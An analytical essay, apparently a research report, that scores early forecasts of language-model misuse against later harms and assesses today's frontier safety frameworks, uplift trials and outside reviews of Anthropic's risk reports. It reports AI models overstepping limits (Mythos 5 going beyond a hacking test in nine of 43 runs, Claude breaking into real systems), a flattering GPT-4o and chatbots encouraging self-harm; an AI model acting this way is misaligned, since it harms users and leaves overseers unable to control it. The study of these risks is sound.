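The documents predicted five of the eight harms that involved deliberate misuse and none of the 11 that didn't. If the five correct predictions had been spread at random over the 19 harms, all five would have involved deliberate misuse about once in 200 tries. The 19 harms aren't a random sample, and merging the three kinds of distress among chatbot users into one would change the odds slightly, but no reasonable relabelling would reverse the result.

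### Four kinds of error

Propaganda is the clearest case of a danger that got too much weight. It accounts for seven of the 24 claims and most of the headlines, yet its measured effects are among the smallest in the table. Extremist text also got too much weight. It was fair to worry about propaganda in 2019, because a small chance of a swung election could deserve attention even though it didn't happen. But that doesn't explain why other dangers got so little attention.

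Other dangers got too little weight even though somebody had noticed them. The main examples are essay cheating, medical advice and, at OpenAI, malicious code.

Some warnings were right but early. The table marks only hacking and impersonation as late, but its five-year limit obscures how early OpenAI's warnings were. Clark recalled that OpenAI saw the misuses of GPT-2 as imminent. If "imminent" means within two years, all four misuse claims in the February 2019 post came true late, because none has a dated case before February 2021.

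A few forecasts came true for reasons the authors hadn't given. The 2018 report expected other kinds of AI to automate hacking, but language models did it. Courts received a lot of generated nonsense, though mostly from careless people rather than saboteurs. The report also had good reason to think political messages could be tailored, but tailoring made them only slightly more persuasive. Forecasts that come true this way are less reassuring than they look, because the reasoning behind them wouldn't have helped anyone find the next problem.

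### Five explanations, tested against the tables

Perhaps the authors thought about attackers and overlooked customers. Clark says this of OpenAI, which had asked what an evil version of itself would do with the technology. This explanation predicts the split between deliberate and unintended harms, but it doesn't account for the claims about bias and energy, which involve no attacker.

A second possibility is that the authors pictured a machine that produces passages of text, not a product that people consult every day. They would then miss harms that build up in conversation, such as dependence, delusions and misplaced trust in invented cases. Most rows fit both explanations equally well, but two favour the second. The documents missed people planning violence, who are attackers by any definition, because these people use a chatbot as an adviser and not as a writer. The GPT-3 paper did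 list cheating by students, who are ordinary customers, because an essay is a piece of text. Two rows are thin evidence, but they suggest that the authors' picture of the product misled them more than their picture of the user did.

The idea that writing was the bottleneck explains why the authors misjudged the size of some harms. Where writing or reading did take most of the work, as with essays and surveillance files, people took up the models much as the argument implied. Propagandists were short of an audience, so easily produced text helped them little, and the authors gave propaganda too much weight. The idea can't explain why they left out chatbots that encourage self-harm, a harm that doesn't depend on how much work writing takes.

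Scope rules do not seem to be the main reason the documents missed unintended harms. Only the 2018 report formally excluded such harms. OpenAI's documents had no such rule, yet they mentioned only two of the 11 in passing and foresaw none. The documents shared some authors, so a habit of thinking about security may have carried over.

Finally, OpenAI watched public forums, where capable groups don't discuss their plans. No known mistake in the table came from this gap in its monitoring. If the gap had caused a serious error, evidence should have emerged by now that states or professional criminals were secretly using GPT-2 or the first GPT-3. None has become public in about six years, although an intelligence agency could have kept such use hidden.

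### Right about the outcome, wrong about the date

Clark compares his old forecasts to a trader's, because a trader can be right that a price is wrong and still go bankrupt before the price corrects. He thinks people who understand a technology can often predict what will happen, but are poor at predicting when, at what scale or how severely.

The tables support him on all three. The GPT-2 warnings were early, and the documents contained almost no testable claims about scale or severity. However, his reading is very hard to refute, because a forecaster who set no deadline can always say that a failed prediction hasn't come true yet. Clark was also judging his own work, and he wrote in June 2024, before the extortion and espionage cases of 2025 and before most of the lawsuits over suicides. He was therefore right to add "so far" to his remark that the misuses were less significant than OpenAI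 had expected.

He regrets that OpenAI ran no experiment on impersonation, though it did test whether people believed synthetic news. More experiments would have made the warnings easier to check but not necessarily better balanced, since fake news was among the best-tested dangers in 2019 and also the most overrated.

### The case that GPT-2 was a false alarm

The argument over GPT-2 returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Two months later, the company released a version with safeguards to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this the same "scare, hype, release" routine that OpenAI had used in 2019. He pointed out that some of the same people were involved, including Clark and Dario Amodei, who had both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement,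 and no catastrophe followed.

Marcus is right that a company gains from describing its product as alarmingly powerful. But a temporary delay always ends in a release, so the release can't show whether the alarm was false. To judge the alarm, we need to know what would have happened without the delay and what people did with the time.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) also says that the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never materialised, but it contrasts the evidence published for the two models. OpenAI's GPT-2 post offered only samples of prose and a list of possible misuses. Anthropic published specific findings about Mythos, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181.

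"False alarm" is therefore a fair verdict on GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back, but a poor one on text generators in general, which were OpenAI's larger concern, since 12 of the 24 claims came true on time. Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because one side is judging GPT-2 and the other the technology in general.

### The case that the worried minority was right

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) compares the records of people who dismissed AI as hype with those of people who expected rapid and dangerous progress. He cites the writer Ed Zitron as an example of the first group. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. For the second group, Bregman cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 foresaw AI agents that browse the web and do tasks on their own.

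His best argument is that the second group used a simple method that worked. They looked at the growth in chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the abilities of the resulting models, and assumed these trends would continue. An earlier check of *AI 2027*, their boldest scenario, had found progress in 2025 running behind the predicted pace, but by November 2026 Bregman put the world five months ahead of it. The evaluation group METR had just found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

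The comparison is between one of the least accurate sceptics and one of the most accurate worriers, so it may exaggerate the gap. More importantly, Bregman concedes to the sceptics that the worried group's success has been about capabilities. The early warnings show the same pattern. In them, 80% of capability claims were borne out, but no forward-looking harm claim was fully borne out. Kokotajlo also predicted technology much better than propaganda. A good record of predicting what models will be able to do is a strong reason to expect very capable models, but a weaker reason to trust the same people's account of how the damage will happen.

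### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the difference between capability and harm by separating the invention of a method, the making of products from it, and people's decisions to adopt those products. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which doesn't mean it is unimportant.

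In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that nobody can predict AI's social effects from the technology alone, because those effects come from how people and technology interact. They note that the harm from AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most people, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen.

They also expect much of the defence to happen outside the model. *AI safety is not a model property*, from their earlier newsletter AI Snake Oil, uses phishing as its example. The malicious part is the page that the email links to, which the model has no access to. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses can catch that page whoever wrote the message. The same argument applies to disinformation. The newsletter cites research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about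 50 times as much as false ones, so a model that refused to write falsehoods would still be useful to a propagandist.

This view fits the two tables best, since it accounts for both the danger that the warnings overrated and the ones they missed. Its weak point is the claim that diffusion is slow. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in four years, and the harms from ordinary use arrived because adoption was quick. Organised attackers, who already had methods that worked, did adopt the models slowly. Defences outside the model also have a mixed record. Platforms removed many propaganda accounts, but AkiraBot still posted spam on at least 80,000 websites.

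Opponents think the theory will fail as models improve. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. The theory's supporters have conceded that technical progress is fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and see human and organisational change as the bottleneck. They and Bregman now disagree mostly about whether institutions can hold back the effects of very capable models, which a record of harms from much weaker models can't settle.

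### Did holding back GPT-2 prevent any harm?

The staged release of GPT-2 did cause a delay, but a short one. Toby Shevlane calls it "a partial success" in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2.

Money was less of an obstacle than it seemed. Google gave the replicators free computing, apparently to show off its AI chips. Connor Leahy's share was worth about $43,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, but one of them said that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. By Clark's estimates, the cost of training GPT-2 then fell from at most $100,000 in 2019 to $500 in 2024, or by nearly two thirds a year on average. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five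 years later*, puts the 2024 cost at around $20 for a similar model.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it, and Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around the model had made copying it more attractive. But other groups held back because OpenAI had. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs both said they would follow OpenAI's schedule, and Nvidia published the code for a larger model but not the model itself. These groups often held back out of courtesy or fear of bad publicity, and AI21 thought the danger was overstated. Nobody knows whether the delay led to more copies than it prevented.

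We can roughly test whether delaying GPT-2's full release prevented misuse. From November 2019, anyone could download the full model and use it without safeguards or company monitoring. If the delay had been preventing misuse, some should have followed. About seven months later, the GPT-3 paper still reported no successful deployments for misuse. Finding no cases in seven months is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of up to about three cases per seven months. So a seven-month delay probably prevented no more than about three cases of the kind OpenAI could detect. If OpenAI could detect only a tenth of all cases, the limit would be about 30, which is still small compared with what later models made possible.

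Any benefit also has to be weighed against how much the delay hurt defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) weighs how much publishing research helps people misuse it against how much it helps others protect against that misuse. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, thought defenders had more to lose, and told Shevlane that withholding the model was the biggest danger. The harm to defenders was probably small too, because researchers could email Zellers for a copy of the largest Grover and detectors have never worked very well.

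The best case for the delay concerns later, more dangerous models. Leahy had meant to publish his copy of GPT-2 even after OpenAI explained the risks to him. He changed his mind when a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the model itself was fairly harmless but that laboratories needed to get used to being careful. According to The Decoder, the industry adopted testing and safeguards before release rather than withholding models. GPT-2's example may have contributed to this, but a company that sells access to a model also has commercial reasons to keep it private and avoid scandals.

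Nobody can now run the comparison needed to separate those causes for GPT-2. Mythos offers a better chance, because Anthropic first gave it to companies such as Microsoft and Google specifically so that they could find and repair flaws before others exploited them. Investigators could count the flaws repaired in those months, then check how often attackers later tried to use them on computers without the repairs. Frequent attempts would be direct evidence that the head start had protected people who installed the repairs.

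## What the record implies for threat models written now

AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they watch for and the level of ability, called a threshold, at which they promise stronger precautions. Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who could do what damage and how. These threat models can go wrong in the same ways as the early warnings, which predicted abilities well but missed most of the harm from ordinary use.

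### What the companies track

The main frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Tracked, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
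| Hacking | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Loss of control | Under research | Threshold for AI that could sabotage high-stakes work | Lower-level threshold for stealth |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |

Of the 19 harms in the recall table, 15 fall outside all three frameworks, including every harm to people who confided in chatbots. Automated break-ins and attacks that nobody told the model to make fall within at least one framework. Google's manipulation threshold could cover influence campaigns, and help with planning violence counts if the weapon is biological or chemical.

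Even the other four are too small to qualify. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Binance theft was far smaller, and so were all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Those two tests exclude a lot of ordinary fraud, and probably any dependence on a chatbot that grows over months.

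The companies chose this narrow scope deliberately. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and a framework that covered everything would probably be too broad to protect well against any particular harm. But the 2018 report also left unintended harm for others to address, and OpenAI's later documents didn't cover it. A reader who treats a framework as a complete list of risks will be similarly unprepared for the harms it leaves out.

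### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested new models for their power to persuade people and treated the result as a possible reason not to release them. It then dropped persuasion from its framework for these decisions. OpenAI said the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where content came from. It said it would rely instead on its ban on political campaigning with its products and on investigations of misuse.

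*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects faked media, thought the change was a mistake because models were getting more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children.

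The evidence on propaganda mostly supports OpenAI. Influence campaigns have had small measured effects, and investigators have caught many of them by watching how people use the models. Radsch's objection has held up better than the one about elections. Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The old persuasion tests might not have caught this, since they were designed with political manipulation in mind, but the model did influence individuals in conversation.

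OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a second framework, which covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). It published this framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### Biological weapons

None of the 24 early claims concerns biological weapons. The 2018 report used such weapons as a comparison, and OpenAI's GPT-2 post mentioned biotechnology only as a field that had long debated what to publish. So the early authors have no track record on the danger that comes first in all three frameworks.

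Researchers have tested whether language models help people create biological threats by running uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating such a threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

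Later models helped people more with written tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those written with the internet alone. Anthropic released that model with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with access to models answered biology problems about four times as accurately as those without.

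Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted tasks modelled on building a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, against 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), though that gap could be due to chance.

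The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so models might have cut the success rate by four fifths or nearly tripled it. The models also dated from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. Still, a model that greatly improves a written plan may help much less with the lab work. A threat model that treats knowledge as the main obstacle could be repeating the early error about propaganda, which was to assume that writing was the main obstacle.

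### The Mythos restriction as a live test

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and warned that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe. Two months later Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

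| Claim of April 2026 | Type | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is far better at turning flaws into working attacks | Capability | Borne out |
| It is far better at finding flaws | Capability | Cannot be judged on Epoch AI's evidence |
| Other models will soon have similar abilities | Capability | Borne out |
| The spread of these abilities could cause severe damage | Harm | Not yet due, since no deadline was given |

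The third claim came true quickly. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved about three quarters as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. The Security Institute's later tests support that rating. The restriction therefore gave defenders only a matter of months.

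By at least one measure, progress wasn't unusually fast. The evaluation group METR (2026) ran the successor Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and judged it roughly on trend. That doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because METR tested general software and research work. METR added that its tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of what the model could do.

As in the early record, the forecast was about deliberate misuse, but some of the harm since then was unintended. The restriction was meant to keep the model away from malicious people, but nobody had told Mythos 5 to misbehave in a hacking test by the Security Institute. It was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the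 model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### What outside checking adds

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its own models every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) into numbered claims. This is an improvement on the early documents because a critic can attack one claim at a time. But the wording is still vague. One claim is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which might mean 55% or 80%.

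Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the models' training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

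The public verdict of "low" looks the same whether it rests on limited ability or on safeguards. But an argument from limited ability stops holding as models improve, while an argument from safeguards can hold for as long as the safeguards do. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

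The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. METR had much more non-public data for a second review in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. METR had been harsher on the February report, finding in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

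Preparing for an outside check can uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic had searched its records for cases where Claude broke into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while staff were gathering material for METR to review, they found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed.

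Anthropic still controls much of the review process. It selects the outside reviewers, subject to the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, though its policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company. The policy requires a full outside review only if the report is heavily redacted and Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

### Writing a threat claim that someone can grade

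Outside reviewers can do little with a claim that has no clear meaning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies because they don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could show to be false.

Google's hacking threshold is an example. According to Google, a model reaches it when it helps people enough with major cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't include an actor, a sum of money or a date. It doesn't need a date because it is a trigger for precautions, but a forecast based on it would need one. The table restates the threshold as three linked claims, with invented numbers.

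| Part | What to settle | Rewritten hacking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who does it, with what skill and money | A criminal group without state backing |
| Capability | What the model can do | It takes over a simulated company network while human defenders respond |
| Adoption step | What people do with it outside research | The group breaks into at least 50 organisations, with a model doing most of the work |
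| Harm | Who suffers, and how much | Those organisations lose at least $1 billion |
| Date | When the claim expires | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | A number for each step | Capability 90%, adoption 60%, harm 5% |
| Resolution rule | Whose evidence counts | A government test; then a report by police, a court or the model's supplier; then audited accounts or court findings |
| Safeguards assumed | What has to keep working | The supplier's refusals and account monitoring, as they stood in December 2026 |
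| Review date | When someone grades it | 30 June 2028, because investigations are slow |

Suppose the first two steps happen by the deadline. The Brier scores, where lower is better, then depend on the losses.

| Claim | Score if the losses stay below $1 billion | Score if they reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adoption, 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Harm, 5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.36 |

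In the first case the forecaster easily beats someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25. In the second the forecaster does worse, and the table shows that the mistake was in the step from adoption to harm. One bad score doesn't prove that the 5% was wrong, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. A company would need to publish many such claims to show whether its forecasts are accurate. Google's original definition would fit either outcome, because "expected harm" can go up without any attack.

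The row on safeguards is included because people often assume that protections are working when they aren't. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and afterwards it lowered its assessment of its past protection against known chemical and biological weapons. If forecasters don't record which safeguards they assumed, a grader can't distinguish a bad forecast from a good one that turned out wrong because a safeguard failed.

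Threat models need separate claims about harms from ordinary use, with a user in place of the attacker. A developer could ask what happens if people consult the model every day and it is wrong or too agreeable. One resulting claim might be that, by the end of 2027, a court will hold a chatbot company liable for a user's death.

Past incidents can suggest risks to include in a threat model. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents, using features such as who its users are and how they interact with it, and returns the most relevant ones. In a test, a language model chose the tool's suggestions over those of a simpler method 86% of the time. The test measured whether the suggestions looked relevant, not whether the products later caused those harms. A tool built on past incidents will also tend to miss new kinds of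 harm, as chatbot dependence would have been in 2019.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Some behaviour is so rare that a test of a thousand questions will probably miss it, although a model that answers billions will show it often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating in advance how often such behaviour will occur.

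A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a question 9,999 times and give a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth. The researchers estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each test question, even if none has appeared. They found that −log p for the riskiest question shrinks by roughly a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test questions and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

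In a made-up example, the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4.

| Questions asked | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
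| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Small risks also add up, even when no single question is especially bad. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases, and in 72% across a wider range of settings. The method underestimated the figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Fewer underestimates are useful in a safety test because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

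A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the largest trials involved only hundreds of thousands of questions. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Someone has to name the behaviour first, so the method could have estimated how often GPT-4o would encourage a suicidal user only if OpenAI had thought to test for that. Even then, it would have forecast only what the model writes, and someone would still have had to estimate the harm.

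### Does a record of common harms say anything about catastrophes?

A defender of the frameworks could argue that the record is irrelevant to judging them. Spam and bad essays are common enough to count, but a pandemic caused by a terrorist might happen once or never, and a danger can deserve great effort even if it probably won't occur. On this view, a group that misjudged fake news could still be right about biological weapons.

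The defender is right about the numbers. ChatGPT came out about four years ago, and AI has not caused a catastrophe of the size in OpenAI's definition since then. Even if the chance of one had been 53% every year, four years without one would still happen about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The record so far therefore rules out almost nothing about the risk from past models, and even less about the risk from the more capable models of 2027.

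People can grade predictions about the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. That is one success every 50 years on average. If a model triples their chances, the average becomes one every 17 years, and nobody could wait long enough to see the difference. A laboratory trial could detect the tripling in a few months. If 6% of beginners succeed without a model and 18% with one, a trial of about 230 people has roughly an 80% chance of showing it. Beginners in a trial aren't terrorists, so the result would need interpretation, but it would test the step the threat model depends on.

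The defence also fails where a catastrophe forecast assumes, as the early warnings often did, that the part of a job a model can do is the part that was holding people back. This assumption can be as wrong about viruses as it was about propaganda. Biologists with laboratory experience may judge the obstacles better than AI researchers judged the market for fake news, and they can show that they do by predicting the results of uplift trials before the trials are run.

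None of this means catastrophes are less likely than the frameworks assume. The early authors overrated propaganda, but they failed to foresee 14 of the 19 harms, including most of those linked to deaths. Someone who expects today's threat models to contain similar errors has reason to worry less about some of the listed dangers and more about unlisted ones.
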